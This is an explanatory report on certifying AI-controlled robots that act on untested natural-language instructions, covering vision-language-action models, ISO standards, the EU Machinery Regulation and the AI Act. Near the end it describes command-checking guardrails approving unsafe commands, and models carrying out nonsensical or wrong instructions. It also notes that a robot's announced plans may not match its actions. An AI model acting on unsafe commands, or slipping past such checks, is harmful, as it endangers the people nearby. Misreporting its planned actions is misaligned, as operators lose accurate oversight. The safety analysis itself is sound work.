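# Safety certification of AI-controlled robots that act on instructions they were never tested on

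## What certification means for a robot that takes open-ended instructions

In safety certification, an assessor examines a product and states in writing that it meets certain requirements under certain conditions. The process is well established for industrial robots. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, engineers identify how it could hurt someone while doing it, and the assessor checks that they have dealt with each danger. This process fits robots controlled by large neural networks badly, because a person can ask one, in ordinary speech, to do something nobody programmed it to do. A request is a *novel instruction* if nobody tested its combination of task, objects, people and place before the robot's release.

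A care home might use a wheeled robot with two arms in its kitchen. The manufacturer has tested the robot on clearing tables, fetching cups and carrying covered trays to the dining room. Then a care worker points at a full, open pot of nearly boiling soup and tells the robot to take it to a resident by the window. The manufacturer never tested the robot with such a pot, in that room, with that resident, but the robot will attempt the job anyway. A certificate is useful to the care home only if what the assessor wrote months earlier still holds in this situation.

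### From a sentence to a movement

A robot can turn the care worker's sentence into motion in two basic ways. In the older one, a language model acts as a planner and calls skills from a fixed library. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a bottle of water from the kitchen, which the planner maps onto skills such as moving to a location and grabbing an object. For the soup, the plan might be to go to the stove, grasp the pot, go to the window table and put the pot down. Engineers can test each skill separately, but they can't test in advance every order in which the planner might call the skills or every object it might apply them to.

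The newer approach replaces the library with a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and the instruction and outputs motor commands. The model is a *learned policy*, a neural network whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. It learns mostly by imitation. As the roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes it, someone remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the network learns to reproduce what the operator did.

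Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this down precisely. At time *t* the policy π receives an observation *O*, an instruction *L* and some earlier context *S*, and assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions *A*. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to maximise the average, over all the demonstrations, of

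log π_θ(*A_t* | *O_t*, *L_t*, *S_t*)

This objective trains the robot so that the demonstrators' movements are as probable as possible, and it has no term for injury. If the demonstrators were careful with hot pots, some of that care may carry over to the robot, but the robot has to extrapolate if no demonstration included a hot pot.

How a model outputs movement also affects safety. Some models divide each dimension of movement into 256 steps and predict a step for each dimension in turn, the way a language model predicts words. Poria and colleagues put the speed of such models at three to five predictions a second, so a robot rolling at one metre per second covers 20 to 33 centimetres between predictions. Other models add a smaller network that generates a stretch of smooth, continuous motion at once, which suits fast control better but takes more computing power to train.

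Current systems often stack the two approaches. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model takes the request, works out the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the body. When told to put a watering can in a bin on a low shelf, a humanoid walked to the table, picked up the can, stepped over to the shelves and set it down in the right place. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several general-purpose language models with no special robot training control of robot bodies, at levels ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. In a stacked system, either part can cause a failure. The planner can send the soup to the wrong person, or the policy that moves the body can tilt the pot.

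### What such robots could do at the end of 2026

Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind released on 10 November 2026, can do many tasks, but some much more reliably than others. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The company tried it on more than 200 real tasks, and the technology outlet 智东西 lists some of the results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, which its predecessor had never managed, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets from loose bins and sorted them in order with 96% success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), adds that the company did not disclose how many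 attempts that figure was based on or how long the trial ran.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), tested general-purpose models on a simulated humanoid the same month. Each model got five practice runs per task and then ten scored runs, each with a different room, lighting and layout. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 runs. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A robot with these results would reach the window table without trouble but would have more difficulty with the pot.

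These success rates don't measure safety. In the Artificial Analysis test, a robot watering plants can spill up to 20% of the water and still score a full success, but the same allowance would be dangerous with hot soup. A robot can also bump into somebody while completing a task. But most failures are harmless, such as failing to take a mug off its hook. A success rate alone therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on the injury rate.

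### The ordinary procedure

For a conventional machine, engineers follow a method set out in the international standard ISO 12100. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a lecture chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists the steps as defining the machine's limits, identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risk, and proposing measures to reduce it.

Suppose the machine is a robot arm that stacks boxes on a pallet. The limits might be boxes of up to 15 kilograms, indoors, from one conveyor to one pallet, with trained staff nearby. Within those limits, the engineers list what could go wrong: the arm pins someone against a post, the gripper drops a box on a foot, or the arm starts while a technician is cleaning it. For each hazard, they estimate how bad the injury would be and how likely it is, considering how often people come close and whether they could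 get out of the way. Where the risk is too high, they have to reduce it in a fixed order. They first change the design, such as by using a slower arm or rounder edges. Then they add protective devices, such as a fence with a gate switch that cuts the power. Warnings and training come last and address only the remaining risk. The engineers then repeat the assessment, since a fence can create a new place where someone could be trapped.

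People loosely call a machine "certified" on the basis of several different documents. Laws are binding and general. For example, the EU's Machinery Directive, which a new Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027, requires that a machine not start unexpectedly. Standards bodies publish technical standards with the detail that the law leaves out, and manufacturers usually show that a machine meets the law by following a standard on the European Commission's official list. The manufacturer then signs its own declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. Lundteigen explains that manufacturers can choose to bring in an independent assessor, whose code then appears on the label. Here, "certification" means only the assessor's statement, which can be limited to one part of a robot, such as its emergency-stop circuit.

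### How reliable a protective device has to be

*Functional safety* is the part of engineering that deals with whether protective devices work when they are needed, such as a fence switch when someone opens the gate. Its basic unit is the *safety function*, which is a function of the machine, such as a protective stop, whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. On the care-home robot, one safety function might run from a laser scanner that detects legs, through a controller, to the wheel brakes.

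ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by *performance level*, from a to e. DGUV, the German accident insurance body, places this grading in the second stage of risk reduction, which involves protective devices. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to do its job. The standard used to call this quantity a probability and now calls it an average frequency, but DGUV notes that the change makes no technical difference. The ranges below come from *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by Keyence, which makes safety sensors. The right-hand column converts them for one machine that runs day and night.

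| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Level d means an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. A thousand robots running around the clock at level d would have between one and nine such failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a failure can injure a person only if they are in the way before someone notices the fault.

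For comparison, a robot that attempts one pick a minute and succeeds 96% of the time fails 2.4 times an hour, more than two million times the upper limit for level d. The comparison is a bit unfair, since dropping a bracket is less serious than losing a brake, but it shows why engineers don't use a learned policy as the brake. Google DeepMind's models can detect a person entering the work area and stop, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes that feature, for the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

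A performance level also doesn't cover whether the safety function is the right response to a given situation. The switch maker IDEC quotes the standard's definition, which concerns the ability to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions". A level-d stop will almost certainly stop the wheels, but stopping them hard may be unsafe when the robot is carrying an open pot of soup at the height of a seated person's face. The hazard list will include that risk only if someone has thought of it.

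### The step that breaks

The first difficulty is defining the machine's limits. According to Lundteigen, the Directive's description of a machine includes performing "a well-defined task". The later steps of certification depend on that definition. Engineers go through the tasks to find hazards, size the protective devices for those hazards, and test the machine on the tasks they listed. If buyers can add tasks by talking to the robot, the list of hazards has no natural end and the tests cover only a sample of unknown quality.

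If the care-home robot can handle 40 actions, 200 objects, 15 places and 30 residents, there are 3.6 million combinations. At ten minutes each, one robot would need about 68 years of non-stop testing to try every combination once. This estimate leaves out requests with more than one step.

Nobody needs to test every instruction. Manufacturers sell cordless drills without trying them on every wall, but the person holding the drill decides what to drill and can read the warnings. With a robot, a care worker supplies only one sentence, and the software determines the grip, route and speed, and whether to act at all. Engineers could also group requests by type of danger. This probably works for purely physical dangers, since the same limit on how hard the arm can push applies whether the robot is carrying soup or laundry. It works much less well where the danger depends on what an action means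 in context. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that the movement of pouring from a kettle is the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

Barez goes further and argues that no factory test can predict what such a model will do with an unfamiliar object in a messy room. Tests cannot predict this with certainty, but the claim is too strong because tests on varied scenes do give an assessor some evidence. How much they give depends on how well the policy's behaviour carries over from one situation to the next, and so far it has often carried over poorly. Poria and colleagues report that models trained on more than a million recorded episodes were still often brittle in new environments. Kim and colleagues also call exhaustive specification and testing infeasible for robots with open-ended tasks, though theirs is a position paper that relies more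 on argument than on measurement.

*Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, a call for proposals from the US military's research agency DARPA, describes current assurance methods as "inadequate" for robots that run on large pretrained models and take directions in natural language. It gives three reasons. Tools that mathematically verify neural networks work in narrow cases but do not scale to models of this size. Training a model to behave well does not make it robustly well-behaved. No existing method accounts for the complex situations that a robot may meet in an unrestricted environment.

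DARPA had good reason to present the problem as large in its funding call, which closed in January 2025, before the robots described above existed. But better robots do not by themselves answer any of the three points. The programme is also small. Each award pays between $100,000 and $300,000, enough for about one person's work for a year, and DARPA lists the topic as still in progress. The agency also invited negative results, such as a proof that for any robot of a certain kind, some short instruction will always produce a certain bad behaviour. The programme's central question is how far anyone can assure that these robots "will behave only as directed and intended". Even a full answer would not be enough for the care home, because a robot could carry soup exactly as directed to someone who can't safely swallow it.

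### What a manufacturer can offer instead

If the manufacturer can't list the tasks, it can still try to show that the robot is safe without relying on a list. One option is *external limits*: caps on force and speed, a minimum distance from people, and a component outside the learned policy that checks its commands and blocks unsafe ones. Barez favours this approach and wants safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that the arms cannot enter. External limits appeal to assessors because engineers can measure a force or a stopping distance without knowing the instruction. But a force limit is the same whether the robot is carrying cold water or soup hot enough to scald someone.

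*Verification of the policy* checks the network itself, through proofs or large numbers of test runs before release. DARPA's complaint about scale applies most strongly to this approach.

The remaining protection is *the agent's judgement*, the robot's own ability to recognise that a request is dangerous and to refuse it, ask about it or do it differently, perhaps by bringing a half-filled bowl that has cooled for a few minutes. Some dangers seem to require it. Kim and colleagues note that a physical filter cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular context, and that a model that reasons about context cannot prevent a collision in real time. But judgement is also the hardest of these protections to quantify, and written tests of it can mislead. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that models which nearly always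 behaved safely in text often failed in the same situations when they controlled a simulated robot, so a sensible written answer about hot soup is fairly weak evidence that the robot will handle the pot safely.

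## Which rules apply and who assesses the robot

The manufacturer of the care-home robot has to work out which rules the robot must meet and whether anyone outside the company has to check that it meets them. In the EU, the answers change on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. Launer and Karrasch (2026) point out in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* that there is no transition period. A robot that reaches the market on 19 January has to meet only the Directive, but an identical one that reaches it a day later has to meet the Regulation.

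### Is it a machine?

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined "for a specific application". The phrase is awkward for a robot meant to do whatever people ask. One of the law's recitals (the numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose) equates a specific application with "the well-defined operations for which the product is designed".

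On a strict reading, a robot with no particular application would be only "partly completed machinery", like an industrial arm that still needs a gripper and a specific use. Whoever gave it an application would then take on the main duties of a manufacturer. That category doesn't fit the care-home robot very well, since it can start work as soon as the staff unpack it. The Regulation also treats a machine as complete if it lacks only the software for an application that the manufacturer foresaw. A company therefore can't avoid its duties by shipping the robot without that software and letting the buyer download it.

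Whether the Regulation applies also depends on where the robot is used. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment already covers them, as it does for a washing machine with Wi-Fi. A company that sells a robot only for private homes might claim this exclusion, although lawmakers probably didn't have robots with arms in mind. The Regulation also exempts machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories. A care home is a workplace, so the Regulation almost certainly covers the kitchen robot.

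### When an outside assessor is compulsory

An outside assessor is optional for most machines, and Annex I lists the exceptions. For the categories in Part B, such as circular saws, the manufacturer can still do without one if it fully applies *harmonised standards* (those on the Commission's official list) and they cover every relevant requirement. Manufacturers of Part A machines don't have this option, as the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm, and must involve a *notified body*, an assessment organisation that a member state has officially approved.

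Four of the six entries in Part A are familiar workshop products, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are new and cover safety components, and systems embedded in machines, that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The notified body can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or verify a single unit.

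Neither part lists robots as such. A humanoid whose arms are controlled by a large neural network can therefore go on sale on the manufacturer's signature, provided that the network performs no safety function. On the care-home robot, a laser scanner, a controller and brakes protect people's legs, while the vision-language-action model only controls how the robot carries the pot. If the company replaced the scanner with cameras and a neural network that recognises people, Part A might apply, but only to that system. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, in which the assessors agree on common positions, states in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) that the notified body assesses the embedded system and not the complete machine. An outside assessor may therefore never examine the vision-language-action model, although it is the part of the robot most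 likely to cause a spill.

This gives manufacturers an odd incentive, because a company that openly relies on the model's judgement for safety could face more scrutiny than one that relies on it without saying so. Under the Regulation, a safety function is one that serves a protective measure against a risk. Suppose a company writes in its risk assessment that the model will refuse to carry open pots of hot liquid, and that this reduces the risk of scalds. The refusal then looks very much like a safety function performed by machine learning, and the company may need a notified body to assess it. If the company leaves the refusals out of its risk assessment, the same model needs no outside check, though the company would still have to reduce the risk of scalds in some other way or warn buyers that the risk remains.

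### The dispute over frozen models

Part A depends on the term "self-evolving", which the Regulation doesn't define. Most neural networks in products learn during training, after which the developer freezes their weights until someone installs a new version. It isn't obvious whether such a network's behaviour counts as self-evolving.

Zoder (2026), in *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230*, thinks a fully trained system that no longer develops falls outside Part A, as do Launer and Karrasch. Zoder advises the Austrian metal technology industry and represented Austria when officials drafted the old Directive. He relies on recital 55, which exempts software that is incapable of learning or evolving. The Regulation also refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards that arise as its behaviour evolves over its lifecycle. These passages support the same reading because they make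 most sense for a machine that keeps changing after the sale.

Balaire, of the testing company Intertek, takes the opposite view in *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025). He argues that the test should be whether a system's behaviour came from learning, not when the learning took place. He includes frozen networks and systems adapted from foundation models, which would cover any vision-language-action model that performed a safety function. Nemko, another certifier, goes further in *EU Machinery Regulation*, stating that a machine needs a notified body whenever an AI system performs a safety function in it.

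The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better. Balaire cites no article or recital for his broader reading, but there is some support for it in the text. The justification for outside assessment in recital 54 is these systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and freezing a network does not make it less opaque. The exemption in recital 55 also requires that the software be both incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen vision-language-action model arguably meets the first condition, but it is hard to see how it meets the second, because nobody programmed its functions or can list them.

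Some robots will be hard to classify on either view. A robot might keep notes about where each resident sits and what they asked for last week, which would change its behaviour without changing its weights.

Intertek and Nemko, on one side, sell assessments, while Zoder and the two lawyers, on the other, advise manufacturers that would have to buy them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide, but the chapter on AI safety functions is late. IBF Solutions reported in *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* on 11 November 2026 that the editorial group had not yet fully approved it. Manufacturers therefore had no official guidance on neural networks ten weeks before the rules were due to apply, although the Commission had released chapters on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power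 lines.

In June 2026, Zoder reported a shortage of guidance and test bodies, and efforts to postpone the assessment procedures for the two AI categories by at least 24 months. The amending regulation the EU adopted in July does not postpone them. A cautious manufacturer can involve a notified body anyway or, more cheaply, keep machine learning out of its safety functions, as most manufacturers already seem to do. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the representative of the European standards bodies said that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems.

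### How broad can a task be?

Annex III of the Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements, and one rule in section 1.2.1 bears directly on novel instructions. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not cause it to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This rule is broader than Part A because it covers the control system whether or not AI performs a safety function. But like Part A, it is limited to self-evolving behaviour, so it doesn't apply to a robot that runs on a frozen model if such a model is not self-evolving.

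If it does apply, the movement space is fairly easy to define, since the manufacturer can draw a boundary on a map and make the robot stop there. The task is harder to define. The manufacturer of the care-home robot might try these four definitions.

| Defined task | Does it include the open pot of soup? | What the control system has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Clear tables, fetch cups and carry covered trays to the dining room | No | Every other job, including carrying an open pot |
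| Carry kitchen objects of up to 5 kg, except hot liquids | No | Weight, and whether a container holds hot liquid |
| Help with kitchen and dining-room work | Yes | Jobs that belong elsewhere, such as handing out medicine |
| Do what the staff ask | Yes | Only whether the speaker is a member of staff |

The rule requires a defined task but does not limit how broad the definition can be. The lawmakers also expected machines to become more flexible, and in Recital 12 they describe future machines that solve problems, adapt and work in unstructured places such as construction sites. A manufacturer could argue from this that even the last definition satisfies the rule.

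If the task is to do what the staff ask, nothing they ask for can fall outside it. The rule would still confine the robot to its movement space, but the word "task" would add almost no further restriction. A court would probably resist a reading that weakens the provision this much. A reasonable test would require the manufacturer to name an action that the robot can physically perform and staff might well request, but that the definition excludes, and to show that the control system prevents it. The first two definitions could pass this test if the robot reliably recognises pots and hot liquids. The third might pass, though its boundary is vague, and the fourth fails.

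A broad definition also gives the manufacturer more to assess, because everything within the task becomes part of the intended use, and the manufacturer has to identify its hazards and reduce the risks. A company that defines the task as kitchen work accepts responsibility for hot soup, knives and wet floors. If it defines the task as anything the staff ask the robot to do, nobody could complete the required risk assessment.

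Defining the robot's intended use narrowly doesn't free the manufacturer from considering tasks like carrying soup either. The Regulation requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use against the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A request that a kitchen robot carry soup is easy to predict. Where abnormal use would create a risk, the manufacturer must also design the machine to prevent that use, so a warning about hot liquids in the manual is not enough.

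Under the general principles of Annex III, if the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet a requirement's objective, the design has to approach that objective as far as possible. The manufacturer could also argue, then, that nobody yet knows how to make a general-purpose model stay reliably within its task. I think this argument is weak, and an assessor should be slow to accept it, because a company can always comply by restricting the robot to a fixed set of tested jobs, even if the state of the art may not allow compliance by a robot that also accepts any request.

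Even if the task rule does not cover a frozen robot, other parts of section 1.2.1 apply to every machine. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and nothing the machine is holding, such as a pot, may fall or fly off.

### Records and announcements

Section 1.2.1 also requires two kinds of records. Every machine must log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and the log must cover five years from each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also record data on how their software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions, and keep it for one year.

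The second duty covers only the robot's safety system. If the care-home robot spills soup on a resident, the record should contain what the safety system detected and when it sent the wheels a stop command. The manufacturer does not have to record why the vision-language-action model used that grip or tilted the pot, unless the model is part of the safety system. The Regulation also doesn't specify what a record of a neural network's "decision-making process" should contain. Sensor readings and outputs are easy to store, but they don't explain why the network produced those outputs.

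The resident's family can't demand the data under this provision, because the records are only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They may be able to get it through liability law instead. Launer and Karrasch note that the EU's new product liability rules require a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once an injured person presents a plausible claim.

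Under the section on ergonomics, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must, "where relevant", respond appropriately to people's words and gestures and tell operators what it is going to do and why. An operator is someone who operates, cleans, repairs or otherwise handles the machine. The care worker is an operator but the resident is not, so the duty to communicate planned actions does not cover telling the resident that hot soup is coming.

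It's hard to guarantee that such announcements are accurate, though a robot that makes them is easy to build. In a stacked system, the planner can announce that the robot will carry the pot slowly to the window table, but the policy then determines the grip, route and speed. An assessor would have to compare a sample of announcements with what the robot did next, and the Regulation doesn't specify how often they must match.

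### How machinery left the AI Act's direct requirements

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties include managing risks throughout the system's life, keeping records, allowing effective human oversight, and ensuring accuracy and robustness. According to Launer and Karrasch, AI in a product like a robot is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component or itself a regulated product, and the law for that kind of product must require an outside assessment. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) offer a method for applying these conditions because systems vary too much for a complete list.

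Until July 2026, EU law was due to require machines with high-risk AI to meet both the AI Act's requirements and the Machinery Regulation's. Regulation 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ended this overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

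EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, writes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations, not to remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. EUROGIP is right to leave the effect open, because the Commission must ensure that the AI Act's requirements "are reflected", which could mean copying them faithfully or adapting them loosely.

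The new AI requirements could start to apply more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation does. The move to Section B is only part of the cause, since the same law also postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products to August 2028. In the meantime, Annex III applies in its present form. If a manufacturer follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once these exist, authorities will presume that its high-risk AI meets Annex III.

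In 2025, the notified bodies agreed that an assessor of machine-learning safety functions needn't be a full notified body under the AI Act, as long as it meets certain conditions in that law. They based part of this position on an article of the Act that no longer applies to machinery, so they will presumably have to revise the position.

A bigger problem is that the delegated acts will cover only AI that is high-risk under the two conditions above. The July amendments confirm that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, which seems to include a policy controlling a robot that carries hot soup. But the second condition is met only if the Machinery Regulation also requires an outside assessment. Whether a robot's AI ever has to meet the high-risk requirements, even after 2028, could therefore depend on how the dispute about the word "self-evolving"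 is resolved.

### Which standard fits which robot

Very few standards for AI in machinery are ready. In January 2025, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards covering AI-powered safety features, with the high-priority items due a year later. In April 2025, the standards bodies' representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. By April 2026, the Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 existing standards for use under the new Regulation, and it planned to attach restrictions to those that don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. A manufacturer that fully follows a standard restricted for this reason will still have to show by other means that its AI is safe.

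The main international standards divide robots largely by where people use them.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, and their installation in a workplace | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots in the 2014 edition; service robots more widely in the revision | 2014 edition, with a revision to replace it |
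| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, such as two-legged ones | Under development in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published in 2024 as a technical report, without binding requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI and functional safety, as a technical specification | Draft |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now includes the guidance on contact between robots and people that used to be in a separate document. It suits a robot arm in a factory, but ISO 13482 is a better fit for one in a care home, where residents are frail and have had no safety training. The choice would be harder if the robot had legs. Cutting the power usually makes an ordinary robot safe, but a two-legged robot may fall over, possibly onto a resident. ISO 25785-1 addresses that danger, but for industrial sites. A walking robot in a care home would need a safety argument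 that draws on several standards, and the assessor would have to judge whether they work together.

None of the first three standards was written to establish whether a learned policy will respond sensibly to a request it has never encountered. The two documents on AI and functional safety come closer, but they mainly cover AI in or around safety functions. IBF Solutions describes the 2024 report as the first basis of its kind, and the draft TS 22440 is supposed to turn it into something an assessor can apply.

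ISO 12100, which sets out the basic method, is also being revised. IBF Solutions notes that the draft's section on risk assessment covers unintended self-developing behaviour of AI. In April 2026, France objected that the draft appeared incompatible with the Machinery Regulation because it would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. This matters for a robot that has to hand people things, because it can't work behind a fence.

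### The American and Chinese routes

In the United States, no federal agency approves ordinary workplace robots before sale. Employers have a general legal duty to protect their workers from recognised hazards. The robot standards, including ANSI/A3 R15.06, the US edition of ISO 10218, are voluntary unless a contract or a local rule makes them binding, but large customers and their insurers often insist on them.

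A customer may also want a label from a *nationally recognised testing laboratory*, a private laboratory approved by the federal workplace safety agency OSHA. The laboratory can certify a product line or carry out a *field evaluation*, in which its engineers inspect a particular machine where it is installed. In November 2025, Agility Robotics used a field evaluation for Digit, its two-legged robot for moving containers in warehouses.

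In a field evaluation, engineers can see the actual floor, the people who walk past and the work the robot is doing, whereas an assessor of a product line has to imagine them. For a warehouse robot that moves the same kind of container all day, that covers a good part of what could happen. But the result applies only to that site and reflects the jobs the robot had on the day of the visit. If the care-home robot had passed a field evaluation in November and someone asked it to carry soup in March, the engineers would have evaluated it in that room without knowing about that request. Evaluating every site would also be impractical for a company that wants to sell ten thousand robots.

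China is writing standards for humanoid robots as a class. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has set up a technical committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI, and early in 2026 it published a framework for the standards it intends to develop. Safety and ethics form one of the framework's six branches, and others cover components, complete robots and applications. Covering humanoids as a class could avoid some of the gaps between the ISO standards, which put the same walking robot under different documents in a factory and in a care home. But the framework is mainly a plan, and assessors can't certify much against it until the individual safety standards contain limits and test methods.

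### Who does the assessing, and who pays

The manufacturer usually pays the European notified body or American laboratory that assesses its robot, and it can choose among the approved ones. A recital in the Machinery Regulation encourages notified bodies to lower their fees for small and medium-sized companies, which make up about 98% of the machinery sector. An assessor that turns down too many products may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Member states try to counter this by approving and monitoring the notified bodies, whose common positions also limit how far their assessments can diverge. These safeguards work best where there is an agreed test. There isn't one yet for machine-learning safety functions, so the outcome depends heavily on the individual assessor's judgement.

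NVIDIA's interest is more direct. The company sells chips, simulation software and AI models to robot makers, and it runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which inspects systems that customers build on its products. The US accreditation board ANAB has accredited the lab, which covers functional safety, cybersecurity and AI. Its engineers probably know the hardware better than any outsider and may catch mistakes that a general assessor would miss. NVIDIA would also suffer if a robot with its chips injured somebody.

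But each successful inspection helps NVIDIA sell more of the platform, so the laboratory is poorly placed to conclude that the platform is the problem. Accreditation shows that an inspection body works competently and manages its conflicts of interest, but the conflicts remain. EU law requires a notified body to be independent of the products it assesses, so a manufacturer whose robot is built on NVIDIA's platform can use a Halos inspection as evidence but not in place of a notified body's assessment. The inspection also mainly covers the engineering around the AI. It might establish that the robot's computer detects its own faults and stops the wheels in time, but a robot whose computer has no faults could still give the soup to the wrong resident.

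## Setting the limits of use and finding hazards when tasks cannot be listed

Whichever rules apply, the manufacturer must first set the robot's *limits of use*, which are the tasks, objects, people, places and conditions for which it claims the robot is safe. If the robot will attempt any request, the manufacturer must choose the situations in which it is prepared to defend that claim, and then keep the robot within them.

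Makers of self-driving cars handle a similar problem with an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as dry motorways in daylight. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes such domains for general-purpose AI models, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because nobody can assess a model for every conceivable task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that the parts of the safety standard ISO 13482 relevant to a kitchen robot also depend on its intended use, as well as on the hazards the manufacturer has identified.

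### Four ways to write the limits

The table shows four ways to limit the care-home robot, with invented figures.

| Type of limit | Example | What it excludes | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed skill list | Clear tables, fetch cups, carry covered trays | Every other job | Test each skill, then make requests outside the list and count how often the robot acts anyway |
| Permitted objects and places | Tableware and closed containers up to 3 kg, in the kitchen and dining room | Open pots, knives, medicines, bedrooms | Show the robot permitted and forbidden objects that look alike, and count the mistakes |
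| Ban list | No hot liquids, blades or medicines | Only what is on the list | Request each banned action in many wordings and rooms |
| Limits on physical effects | A maximum contact force, and nothing above 45 °C near people | Any movement or load over a limit, whatever the request | Measure force, speed and temperature with instruments |

A fixed skill list is the easiest to test, but it gives up most of what the buyer paid for. It also works only if the software can't do anything outside the list, as with a planner limited to a skill library. With a vision-language-action model, the manufacturer would have to filter the requests that reach it and hope that the model carries out the permitted ones correctly. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested whether six trained versions of such models would carry out tasks in a simulated kitchen when the instruction was empty, nonsensical,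 impossible or meant for a different task. The paper notes that passing on only commands that an operator has checked deals with empty instructions but leaves a risk from the other kinds. The simulation had one kitchen layout and no dangerous tasks, so it measured whether the models acted on these instructions, not whether doing so could injure someone.

Limits on objects and places leave the robot more useful, but they depend on what it can perceive. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) lists several such constraints. The robot can enforce some of them fairly easily, because it can weigh what it lifts and locate itself on a map. For others, it has to use camera images to judge whether a container holds liquid, or whether signs such as steam show that something is hot. A steel pot taken off the hob ten minutes ago may show no steam but still hold soup hot enough to scald.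 Permitted objects can also be dangerous together, such as a glass of water above a laptop.

A ban list fails whenever its writers didn't think of the danger. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands against constraints. Of 100 unsafe commands, SELP approved 26 and RoboGuard approved 39. In another test, with 30 hazardous tasks in simulated homes, RoboGuard, which relies on rules written in advance, approved 28. A command like "bring the bottle to the person" breaks no rule, even though nobody has checked what is in the bottle.

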